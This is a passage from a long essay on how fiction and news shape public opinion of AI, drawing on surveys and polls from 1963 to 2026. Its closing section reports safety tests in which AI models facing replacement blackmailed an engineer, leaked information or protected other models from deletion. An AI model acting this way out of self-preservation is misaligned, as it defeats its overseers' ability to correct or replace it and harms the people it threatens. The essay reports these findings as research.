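Most of the students, though, thought science fiction contained some truth but greatly exaggerated it, and they put the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. Only two thought it highly realistic, and six thought it entirely unrealistic. The students thought helpful household machines were much more likely. A few had reacted against the films' gloom and become more positive about AI.

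Several students knew the plots second-hand, from friends and internet jokes among other sources. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Journalists also refer to these films. In *From Skynet to Siri*, a master's thesis at the University of Delaware, Obozintsev (2018) examined 64 stories about AI from three American newspapers and CNN. Nine mentioned fictional AI, and five of those nine presented AI as a danger, compared with a third of all the stories. Journalists tended to mention the Terminator when writing about weapons, and HAL when writing about machines that talk or think like people. In any study that compares viewers with non-viewers, the non-viewers may therefore know the story too.

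Vicsek and Pinter attribute the imagination gap to a shortage of hopeful stories. That is plausible, but disasters may be easier to describe than good outcomes even without films. Readers preferred Dante's *Inferno* to his *Paradiso* long before computers existed. Researchers could test the explanation by asking similar students about a technology with no famous films, such as a new kind of battery. If the students found its disasters equally easy to describe, cinema would be a poor explanation. The sample is also small, young and educated, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere, but the contrast between what students could picture and what they expected is probably not unique to Budapest.

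### Whether people who watch more are more afraid

If stories about hostile machines make people hostile to real ones, the heaviest viewers should generally be the most hostile. Mostly they are not.

Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen and gave them an 11-item questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots. People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes, with a correlation of −0.28. The square of that correlation, about 8%, is the share of the variation in attitudes statistically associated with the number of films seen.

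The researchers then looked at each film separately. People who had seen *WALL-E*, *Moon* or *Bicentennial Man*, all of which the researchers classed as positive, had slightly better attitudes toward robots. There was no significant difference for any of the films they classed as negative, including *2001* and *The Terminator*. This is the most direct evidence on HAL in these studies, and it doesn't suggest that seeing *2001* put people off robots.

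The sample was unusual, however. Nearly half the respondents were at a *Blade Runner* event in London, where people had dressed up and bought tickets without knowing which film they would see. The rest answered online. They came from many countries, but most were presumably interested in cinema. The questionnaire also did not record how long ago they had seen each film.

Brewer and colleagues had a better sample and questioned 1,205 of their respondents again in September and October 2020. Both times, they measured support for AI on a scale from 0 to 4, with questions about developing it, funding research on it and banning it. They tested whether people's viewing habits in March predicted their support in the autumn, after adjusting for their support in March, education, income, politics and several other factors.

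Science fiction viewing made almost no difference on average. Each step up the viewing scale was associated with a rise of 0.02 points (standard error 0.03), so the true figure could plausibly range from about −0.04 to 0.08. Following technology news had a clearer link, at 0.10 points per step.

The near-zero average concealed two opposite patterns. The figures below are the model's predictions for support in the autumn.

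| Habit | Does not watch science fiction | Watches it regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Never follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
| Follows it regularly | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Never talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Talks about it regularly | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Viewers who followed the news became more favourable, and viewers who often discussed technology became less so. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the mostly positive news helped viewers dismiss the menacing films as exaggerated, while conversation kept the films in mind because people enjoy talking about a murderous computer more than a helpful one. Both are reasonable guesses made after the fact. The interactions increased the variation the model explained by less than one percentage point, and the table shows the model's extremes, so the findings are weak evidence until someone replicates them.

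This survey is also a weak test of cultivation, even though it followed people over time. Most adults in 2020 had been watching films for decades. If those films had made someone wary of AI by the age of 30, that wariness would already have been present in March, and the researchers adjusted for people's attitudes in March. They could therefore detect only what half a year of viewing habits added. They also compared people's attitudes within March, which avoids this problem, and again found no significant link with viewing, but data from a single point in time cannot establish cause and effect.

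Nader and colleagues asked people where they learned about AI instead of measuring their viewing hours. Of the respondents, 560 named entertainment, almost as many as the 572 who named the news. Those who named entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to expect it to replace jobs, but so were people who got their information from the news.

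Whether people found the films realistic seemed to matter more. Nader and colleagues report that those who found AI on screen realistic were 1.3 times more likely to believe in a takeover. The gap is small in the published counts, where 108 of the 455 people who found it realistic believed in a takeover (24%), compared with 33 of the 175 who found it unrealistic (19%). A standard test on those four numbers alone gives a probability of about 0.19 that chance would produce a gap at least this large. The researchers report a much smaller probability, presumably because they included people who had no firm view on realism.

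Among respondents who leaned either way, 83% of those who found screen AI realistic were optimistic about the future of AI, compared with 64% of those who found it unrealistic. Those who found it realistic were perhaps also slightly more fearful. Robert Lee's respondents in 1963 could similarly find computers both useful and uncanny. The films may have made people more optimistic, but people who already expect great things of AI also have good reason to find the films realistic.

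Science fiction viewers are more clearly favorable in surveys about newer or more distant technologies. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 1,035 Americans about AI programs that make images. People who watched more science fiction tended to support these programs more, as did people who followed technology news more.

In February 2024, another 1,015 Americans answered questions about two technologies that do not exist yet: copying a human mind into a computer, and making other planets habitable. Each step up in science fiction viewing went with 0.31 points more support for copying minds, again on a scale from 0 to 4, and 0.16 points more support for making planets habitable. Respondents also reported how immersed they felt while watching. Immersion accounted for nearly all of the link between viewing and support for habitable planets, but hardly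 any of the link between viewing and support for copying minds, so the evidence for narrative transportation is mixed. The support for copying minds is odd if viewers simply absorb a film's message, since a well-known episode of the series *Black Mirror* shows a man keeping copied minds as captive servants.

Autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision, are the main exception. The political scientists Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans and described the results for Good Authority, a political science website. Before asking about the weapons, they asked half the sample which science fiction films and series they had seen. They asked the other half the same question afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" changed the answers.

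Across the whole sample, neither the name nor the reminder of films had a significant effect. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder increased their opposition. This is roughly what availability predicts, if a reminder works only on people who have seen many films. The effect of the reminder is better evidence of causation than the link with viewing, because the researchers varied the order of the questions, but it appeared only in a subgroup.

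Few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their fears in their own words. Most gave moral or tactical reasons for leaving the decision to kill to humans. Carpenter argues elsewhere that people fear killer robots because the weapons are frightening, not because campaigners chose a frightening name.

The evidence that films affect how people picture AI is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they affect what people fear or support. A student can describe the war against the machines in detail, place it 200 years in the future and still look forward to having a robot that cleans. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of the research, similarly concludes that science fiction is a common frame of reference, but that its effect on lay people is complicated and depends heavily on context.

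### Why science fiction viewers often favour AI

The simplest explanation is that people who already like technology are more likely to watch science fiction, and would probably support AI even if they didn't watch it. Riek and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

An invented example shows how misleading this self-selection can be. Imagine 800 people, half of them technology enthusiasts. Without any films, 80% of the enthusiasts and 40% of the others would support AI. Suppose 300 of the 400 enthusiasts watch science fiction, but 100 of the 400 others do. The table shows how many people would support AI under three assumptions about how the films affect viewers.

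| True effect of the films | Enthusiasts who watch (300) | Others who watch (100) | All viewers (400) | All non-viewers (400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 40 | 280 (70%) | 200 (50%) |
| Lower support by 10 points | 210 | 30 | 240 (60%) | 200 (50%) |
| Lower support by 20 points | 180 | 20 | 200 (50%) | 200 (50%) |

If the films have no effect, viewers are still 20 points more supportive of AI than non-viewers because more of them are enthusiasts. If the films lower viewers' support by 10 points, viewers are still 10 points more supportive, and a careless researcher would report that the films increase support. If the films lower it by 20 points, the two groups are equally supportive. A positive or zero correlation is therefore compatible with films that lower support for AI.

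A researcher who had measured enthusiasm could solve the problem by comparing enthusiasts who watch with enthusiasts who don't. In the middle row, that gives 70% against 80%, which is the true effect. In practice, researchers have to use stand-ins for enthusiasm. Brewer and colleagues adjusted for education, income, reliance on technology, deference to scientists, and how often people followed or discussed technology. After these adjustments, viewing had no significant link with support, which suggests that self-selection explains much of the more favorable results in other studies.

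Adjusting for too many factors can also hide a real effect. If watching *Star Trek* as a child leads someone to read technology news, and the news makes them favour AI, then the series has had an effect, but adjusting for news reading removes that effect from the estimate.

Another explanation is that the films show plenty of useful machines. The results for individual films in the 2011 survey fit this fairly well, since only films with likeable robots were associated with better attitudes. But this explanation also implies that films with hostile machines should be associated with worse attitudes, and they were not. *Moon* was also a small film released only a year before the survey, so its viewers were probably keener on science fiction than viewers of *The Terminator*.

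Familiarity might also reduce fear. Riek and colleagues cite the psychologist Gordon Allport's contact theory, which holds that people become less prejudiced against a group as they meet more of its members, and suggest that seeing robots on screen may count as a form of contact. Lee had found less unease in 1963 among people who worked with computers. HAL is an unusual case, however, because he is charming at first and then kills crew members. Contact theory would be more convincing if every film reduced fear, including those with hostile machines.

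Viewers minded autonomous weapons more than other people did. If they favoured AI only because they liked technology in general, or because robots had become familiar to them, they should have minded the weapons less. The result fits better with the idea that viewers learn fairly specific lessons, for example that a robot can make a good friend but should not decide whom to shoot. Another kind of self-selection could also explain it, if people who worry about military technology seek out films about it. But the effect of the reminder suggests that keen viewers do draw on the films, at least for weapons.

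### What experiments have shown, and what they would need

Experimenters can avoid self-selection by randomly assigning what each person sees. They have done this several times with news articles and pictures, but much less often with whole films.

Obozintsev adapted a newspaper article about software that recognises emotions into four versions. One stressed the benefits, such as better medical treatment. Another stressed the dangers, such as insurers charging more to customers who seem depressed. A third included both, and a fourth neither. In March 2018, 176 students each read one version and answered questions about their feelings and opinions.

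Neither did the alarming version make the students more afraid nor did the encouraging version reassure them. The only significant result was that students who read about both benefits and dangers were more hopeful and enthusiastic. This may well be a fluke, because with 11 or more outcomes and three tests on each, one or two results should look significant by chance.

The lack of other effects is not very informative either. With about 88 students on each side of a comparison, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of around 0.4 standard deviations, a large effect to expect from one short article. A greedy insurer is also very different from HAL. When asked what they thought of when they heard about AI, most students described a threat to humanity, whichever version they had read, and some named Skynet or *The Terminator*. They evidently had these images of AI before the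 experiment.

A 2021 experiment described by Brewer and colleagues came closer to testing the effect of fiction. The researchers combined written arguments with pictures of menacing machines, including Skynet, or of friendly helper robots. Support for AI was highest among people who saw a friendly robot with an argument about progress, and lowest among those who saw a menacing machine with an argument about danger. So fictional images can affect people's answers, at least for a few minutes and when the accompanying text conveys a similar message. This supports the idea that people use the stories, but the experiment used still pictures in a questionnaire, so it did not test whether films had a lasting effect.

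Psychologists have also shown people a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a leading role. Afterwards, these viewers had a clearer understanding of humanoid robots than people who had watched a control film, but this does not necessarily mean they found the robots more frightening.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to watch several films over a few months. One group would see films with hostile machines, another films with helpful ones, and a third equally gripping films without machines. Beforehand, just afterwards and six months later, the researchers would ask what people pictured when they thought of AI, how likely they thought a machine takeover was, how afraid they felt and which policies they supported. They would report these results separately, and they would ask about AI before mentioning films so that the questionnaire did not remind people of what they had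 watched.

The three theories would then make different predictions. Under cultivation, the change should grow with each film and persist. Under narrative transportation, it should be largest in the people who found the films most absorbing. Under availability, it should be largest just after a film and mostly gone six months later, unless something reminded viewers of the film.

Such an experiment would need about 1,570 people in each group, or about 4,700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between any two groups. If the researchers lost as many people between rounds as Brewer and colleagues did, they would have to recruit about 7,600, which would be expensive but possible.

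Even then, it would measure only the effect of a few more films on people who already know about the Terminator. To find out what people would believe without such stories, researchers would need a case in which something unrelated to people's opinions determined who encountered the stories first. The release of *2001* came close. In the spring of 1968, the film opened in a limited number of large cinemas with special screens, and it reached many other towns only months later. A pollster could have asked Lee's questions in both kinds of town in March and again in the summer and compared the changes, but nobody is known to have done so.

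## How opinion changed once capable systems appeared

Pollsters were already asking about AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so researchers can compare opinion before and after the release, which they can't do for the film *2001*. More people now say that AI worries them. They may also worry about different things, expect trouble sooner, or have used the technology themselves. These can change independently, so the comparison is easy to get wrong.

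### Opinion before ChatGPT

In a survey published in 2019, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal presented 1,078 people in the UK with their four hopes and four fears about AI and asked how excited and how concerned each one made them. Only two, longer lives and easier lives, produced more excitement than concern. The other two hopes, machines that satisfy every desire and machines that give people power over others, produced at least as much concern as excitement, so respondents were troubled partly by AI that did what its makers hoped.

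Americans viewed AI in general more favorably than AI that could outperform them. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 and found that 41% supported the development of AI while 22% opposed it. Asked about machines that could do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person, 34% were pessimistic and 26% were optimistic, and 12% thought the result could be extremely bad, possibly human extinction. But when respondents rated specific problems, they gave priority to privacy, cyberattacks, surveillance and online manipulation.

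Fear of job losses was also well established. In 2017, 72% of Americans told the Pew Research Center that they were worried about a future in which robots and computers could do many human jobs, and 33% were enthusiastic. Some people were evidently both, much as Americans in 1963 could see the computer as both a useful tool and an uncanny mind.

Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries for *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* and grouped their feelings about AI under the four words of the title. The mix of feelings differed between countries, so even before ChatGPT the public had no single view of AI.

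### The jump in 2023

Most of the rise in Americans' worry about AI happened within about eight months. The best evidence is in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). Six times since 2021, Pew has asked American adults whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both.

| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
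|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

The 2021 question was longer and described AI as programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech, but the results were so close to those of December 2022 that the rewording probably didn't matter much. Pew began the December survey twelve days after ChatGPT's release, when few people had tried it, so it is in effect the last measure of opinion before ChatGPT. By August 2023, the share who were mainly concerned about AI had risen by 14 points. Most of the increase seems to have come from people who previously had mixed feelings.

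Since then the figure has stayed within a point of 51%, although AI systems have improved enormously. This may be partly because the question asks only which feeling is stronger. Someone who was slightly uneasy in 2023 and is terrified in 2026 would give the same answer both times. When Fox News asked registered voters how worried they were about AI, 63% were extremely or very worried in December 2025, seven points more than two years earlier (*Voters say go slow on AI development*). By contrast, Gallup (2026), which surveys Americans with Bentley University, found that attitudes improved for two years before cooling in 2026. The changes after 2023 seem to be smaller than the first jump and to depend more on what the pollster asks.

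Young adults' opinions changed the most. Pew found that 31% of people under 30 were mainly concerned about AI in 2021 and 55% in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* (2026). They were less worried than the average adult in 2021 and are now slightly more worried.

Pew's question doesn't mention rebellion or extinction, but Monmouth University asked about extinction both before and after ChatGPT's release. The share of Americans worried that AI could one day threaten the existence of the human race rose from 44% in 2015 to 55% in January 2023. With only two polls nearly eight years apart, nobody can tell how much of that rise came in the two months after ChatGPT's release.

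The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey also covers the periods before and after the release. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first nationally representative survey on sentient AI, meaning AI that can have experiences such as pain. *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary by the survey's organisers, reports that Americans expected more harm from AI in 2023 than in 2021, but also felt more moral concern for AIs and attributed more of a mind to them. The scene in which Bowman disconnects HAL can evoke a similar mix of fear and sympathy.

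In a national survey, support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024, the latest wave. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) give good reason for caution about this trend in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes*. In 2024 they put the same questions to a second sample from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and only 57% of that sample supported a ban. This nine-point gap is larger than the rise in support since 2021. The Prolific sample was more educated and more liberal, and 64% of its members had talked with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the national sample. Adjusting for such differences did not reliably close the gap. Academics often use Prolific, so some of their studies may understate how worried the public is.

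### The polls of autumn 2026

In September 2026 the possibility that AI could kill everyone became front-page news. A researcher left Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, accusing it of "gambling with our lives". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on American companies to slow down together, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports a Politico poll from that month in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Democratic voters were only about ten points more likely to say so than Republican voters.

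The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online between 13 and 15 September, in the middle of the argument. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. The headline about terrified Americans relies on including the moderate-risk group, who were not asked whether they were terrified.

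Two weeks later, 73% of respondents said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a poll from the same month. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried about people using the models to do harm. If HAL stands for the machine that acts against its crew, the fear he represents was common in 2026, but less common than the fear of people using AI to do harm.

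In October, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. The Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a respondent who drives a truck in Minnesota. His main worry is self-driving trucks running day and night on the motorway he drives. He also mentions *The Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and says people relate to that.

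Chapman University's annual survey of American fears came out the same month. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI reached the top ten for the first time, with fear of AI harming the political process ranked third and fear of AI hurting the economy seventh. Chapman had collected the answers in the spring, so the September warnings cannot have affected them.

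*For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* (Popular Science, 2026) reports that 51.9% of survey respondents feared AI harming politics and 51.8% feared a loved one becoming seriously ill. The survey's margin of error is almost four points, too large to rank the third to tenth fears reliably. *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) therefore overstates the difference when it says that people fear AI more than a terminal diagnosis for a relative.

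AI also seems to have climbed the ranking partly because Chapman University asked about new dangers from it, and partly because at least one older fear declined. Chapman's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024) already lists fear of AI replacing people at work, at 46.8%, and *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) has it at 49.2%, so Popular Science is wrong that 2026 was the first year with questions about AI. The 2026 figure for fear of AI hurting the economy is almost the same, at 49.7%. The top fear, corrupt government officials, fell from 69.1% to 61.1% in a year.

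### How wording changes the result

Between 29 May and 3 June 2026, pollsters for The Argument, an online magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters about human extinction from AI. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% said it was likely. A reader comparing this with Politico's 63% might conclude that the number of Americans who feared extinction more than doubled over the summer.

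But the two questions measure different things. A woman who puts the chance at one in ten could truthfully deny in June that extinction is likely, and truthfully call the risk moderate in September. The Politico poll gives three very different results depending on which answers one counts, with no change in anyone's opinion:

| Poll in 2026 | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Politico, September | AI will "almost certainly" destroy humanity | 17% |
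| Politico, September | The same, plus "significant" risk | 37% |
| Politico, September | The same, plus "moderate" risk | 63% |
| The Argument, June | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Quinnipiac, September | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten survival | 73% |

The Argument's 27% lies between the first two rows, roughly where one would expect the word "likely" to fall. The September warnings may also have raised the number, but the difference between the two headlines isn't evidence that they did.

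The choice between "could" and "will" also affects how people answer. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, 41% of Americans were concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race. Quinnipiac asked whether AI *could potentially* threaten human survival, which is much easier to worry about. YouGov also asked about technology in general, so the gap between its 41% and Quinnipiac's 73% has at least two causes.

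The wording of a survey question can change whether more people say AI will help or harm, so a single figure can mislead even when quoted accurately. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reports that 45.4% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, and 34.9% that it would make life worse. In the same survey, 69.5% expected harmful unintended outcomes. When Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good.

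Polls that ask people whether they agree with a statement also tend to find more worry than polls that ask them to weigh worry against excitement. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* cites an Ipsos poll in which 63% of American adults agreed that products using AI made them nervous. Pew's question puts people who are equally nervous and excited in a middle group, which makes up 37% of the public.

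Some results vary less between polls. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held that view in February 2026, with 16% choosing "not sure", which the poll offered as an answer. The Associated Press and NORC reported 64% in October, with hardly anyone undecided. Because the two shares are so close, many of the people who would have said they were unsure presumably chose "about right" instead.

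None of these questions measures how much people care. Only 6% of The Argument's respondents named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI. These voters may not have meant their answer very seriously, or they may have felt that nothing could be done, as Theusch did when he said he could not control where AI was going. Respondents in the 2019 British survey also felt they had no influence over it.

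### What people fear, and how soon

Rebellion was probably never the public's main worry about AI. The problems Americans rated highest in 2018 were mostly things people might do with AI, and the same is true of later polls. In an August 2025 poll, described in a Reuters report carried by Newsmax (*Reuters/Ipsos Poll*, 2025), 77% of Americans worried that somebody would use AI to stir up political chaos, 71% that it would put too many people out of work permanently, and 61% about the electricity it needed. The Independent's *Anxiety about implications of AI is rapidly in the US* (2026), which covers a Stanford University review of the evidence, likewise describes public concern as centred on jobs, the economy, elections and relationships rather than superintelligence.

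The newer worries are about deception and companionship. In the YouGov survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy. Pew Research Center (2025) found that Americans think it's important to be able to tell whether a person or an AI made a picture or text, but many doubt that they can. People need the same ability to recognize a scam that uses a cloned voice. Two thirds of the people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll worried that others would give up human relationships for AI companions. This worry has some basis in how people already use AI. By early 2026, about one in ten Americans used chatbots for emotional support, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

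Loss of control over AI was a question for specialists in 2018, but by October 2026 most Americans wanted the government to treat it as a priority. People seem to have taken on this worry while keeping their others.

There is less evidence on how soon people expect harm, because pollsters more often ask when the technology will arrive. In 2018 the median respondent gave the very capable machines described in Zhang and Dafoe's survey a 54% chance of existing by 2028. In the AIMS survey, the median forecast for sentient AI had shortened to five years by 2023. Pauketat and colleagues summarise the public's forecasts for sentient AI, general intelligence and superintelligence as two to five years. In their national sample from late 2024, 17% thought that sentient AIs already existed and another 38% weren't sure. Among the more experienced Prolific users, 11% thought that they already existed.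 Similarly, Lee found in 1963 that people in direct contact with computers were the least likely to find them uncanny.

People who expect the technology soon do not necessarily expect disaster soon. The Budapest students whom Vicsek and Pinter interviewed put the worst outcomes a century or more away, although half of them spoke after ChatGPT's release. In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The increase shows that more people expect this harm, but not when in those 20 years they expect it.

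### Other countries

Americans are among the most worried people in the world, so US polls are a poor guide to opinion elsewhere. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI. About half were mainly concerned in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, but only 16% were in South Korea. The median across the countries was 34%.

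Ipsos found a similar spread in 2023, when about two thirds of adults in Australia and Britain agreed with its statement about being nervous, compared with about a quarter in Japan. The Japanese figure is consistent with the theory that growing up with Astro Boy and Doraemon prevents fear of robots, but it may also reflect a habit of avoiding strong answers, which survey researchers often find in Japan. South Korea fits the theory about fictional robots less well, because it has a low level of worry without Japan's famous tradition of friendly robots.

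### What moved opinion

Personal use cannot explain much of the 2023 jump, because few Americans had tried ChatGPT by that spring. Use became common later. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who never used AI in everyday life fell from 51% to 38% between April and November 2025, and the share who used it daily rose from 14% to 21%. Pew's measure of concern hardly changed in the same period.

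The flat line is odd, because the people who use AI a lot worry about it less, as the Chapman survey also found. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 40% of users and 60% of non-users are mainly concerned. If users grow from 15% of the population to 60%, overall concern should fall from 57% to 48%:

- at first, 0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 60% = 57%
- later, 0.60 × 40% + 0.40 × 60% = 48%

Concern about AI did not fall as more people used it. Using AI may reassure people, but something else may have frightened them by about the same amount. Or use may have little effect, and the early users were people who already liked technology. David Brancaccio, who reported the Chapman results for Marketplace, couldn't tell from the data which explanation was right. The Fox News poll's results for young adults give some support to the second. Voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 65 to use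 AI every month, yet the share of them who were very worried had risen by 13 points in two years, almost twice the national increase.

News and warnings fit the timing of the jump much better. Between Pew's surveys of December 2022 and August 2023, OpenAI released the stronger GPT-4, thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest systems, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that listed extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Most people could have learned of these events only from the news or from each other. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that by August, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, according to a poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank. But all of this happened within a few months, so Pew's figures can't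 separate the effect of the warnings from the effect of the chatbot they were about.

The warnings of September 2026 should have been a cleaner test, and they seem to have had little effect on at least one measure of opinion. When Quinnipiac asked in late September whether AI would do more good or harm in people's daily lives, the answers were almost the same as in March. That question did not ask about human survival, though, and no earlier poll had used the same wording as that autumn's polls on extinction.

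It is also unclear why people would believe the industry's warnings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while only 26% of Politico's respondents thought that the warnings were a marketing stunt. A person can reasonably hold both views, just as someone who distrusts tobacco executives might still believe one who said that cigarettes were dangerous, since the admission would cost the company money. Many respondents may have held their view before any executive spoke, as Monmouth's early 2023 figures suggest.

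Fear for jobs better explains why worry has lasted than why it rose. That fear was already at 72% in 2017, on a question about robots and computers, and nothing in Pew's series moved with it afterwards. Between 2024 and 2026, the share expecting fewer jobs grew by seven points, while overall concern grew by one. In Chapman's lists, fear of being unemployed rose from 30.1% in 2024 to 44.6% in 2025, but fear of AI replacing workers rose by only 2.4 points, so much of the new anxiety about work must have had other causes.

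Still, CBS News found that people who expected AI to eliminate jobs were more pessimistic about it in general. Balara's *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (2026) reports that 56% of voters thought AI hurt job creation and 21% thought it helped. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released in March, reports that the youngest adults were the most pessimistic about jobs. This may partly explain why their opinion of AI has worsened so much while they continue to use it.

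### Why the films cannot explain the timing

Films about machine rebellion cannot by themselves explain why opinion about AI shifted in the first half of 2023. When ChatGPT came out, *2001* was 54 years old and *The Terminator* was 38. Americans had known both stories for decades, yet in Pew's surveys of 2021 and 2022 fewer than four in ten were mainly concerned about AI.

New films are also unlikely to explain the change. Two with hostile AIs came out between Pew's surveys, *M3GAN* in January 2023 and *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* in July, but they would have had to shift public opinion within a few months, which the whole *Terminator* series had not done. Joe Biden watched *Dead Reckoning* at Camp David, and an aide, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that it gave the president plenty more to worry about. But Reed also said that Biden had already seen fake AI images of himself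 and heard cloned voices.

Biden's case suggests a more careful version of the fiction explanation, in which stories may supply a picture that people don't take seriously until an event makes it credible. For example, a man might have seen *The Terminator* in 1984 and thought it was silly. A survey in 2020 would have found no sign that the film had affected his opinion of AI. If he hears in 2026 that an Anthropic researcher has resigned because the people building the technology believe it could kill everyone, he knows at once what that would look like. The news changes his mind, but it might not have done so as quickly without the film. This would fit the weak link between science fiction and attitudes that Brewer and colleagues found in 2020, before much had happened to make the stories credible.

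The explanation is plausible but hard to test, since it fits almost any result from before 2022. It does predict that worry then rose most among people who knew the stories, and most about the dangers the stories describe. There is little evidence for the first prediction. Pauketat and colleagues' comparison of their two samples implies that people who more often read or watched things about AI felt slightly less threatened by it, although their question combined films with news and product descriptions. The second prediction fits poorly with the polls on politics, jobs and misuse by other people, which are not the dangers HAL or Skynet is famous for. South Koreans are also far less concerned than Italians, although both have had the same chance to see *The Terminator*.

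The explanation better fits how people talk about AI. Theusch mainly feared for his job, but he used a film to describe where the technology might go. Brancaccio did the same with a gentler story, comparing people who fall in love with chatbots to the hero of *Her* (2013). Pew could test whether the films also affect opinions, because it interviews many of the same people year after year. It could ask them which of these films they had seen before 2022, then check whether the viewers' opinions changed more in 2023 than everyone else's.

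## Comparing real AI systems with HAL

Before 2025, people mostly compared real computers with HAL on abilities such as speech, vision and chess. Then AI companies began publishing tests in which a model learned that somebody was about to replace it and threatened that person. BGR's *The '60s Vision Of AI Vs. The Reality In 2026* (2026) called this "a very HAL 9000 approach to survival". Toback's *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That* (2026), a report on models that protected other models from deletion, adapted HAL's best-known line for its headline. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used "I'm sorry, Dave" as a heading for the danger of AI acting on its own.

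Changes in the technology also made the comparison more natural. The chatbots of 2023 mostly wrote text for people to read. By 2025, companies were using AI agents, which read email, run programs and work through tasks in many steps. An agent can act on what it reads, as HAL did after reading the astronauts' lips.

### Tests in which a company replaces the model

In the best-known test, Anthropic's researchers invented a company and told their new model, Claude Opus 4, that it was an assistant there. They gave it emails implying that the company would soon take it offline and replace it with a newer system, and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Its system prompt, the model's standing instructions, told it to consider how its actions would affect its goals in the long term. In the model's safety report, published in May 2025, Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4 threatened to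 reveal the affair in 84% of runs even when the emails said the newer system was more capable and shared its values. The rate was higher when the emails implied that the newer system had different values.

That figure applies only to this scenario, which the researchers designed so that the model could either blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When Claude Opus 4 had other options, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge, it strongly preferred them. Anthropic describes the extreme actions as rare and difficult to elicit, though more common than in its earlier models. It saw no sign of the same tendency in ordinary use.

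In June 2025 Anthropic published a wider test of 16 models, again set in fictional companies. Fortune (2026) reports that models from several developers blackmailed officials or leaked sensitive information to competitors, sometimes against explicit instructions. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, and models from OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so in about 80%.

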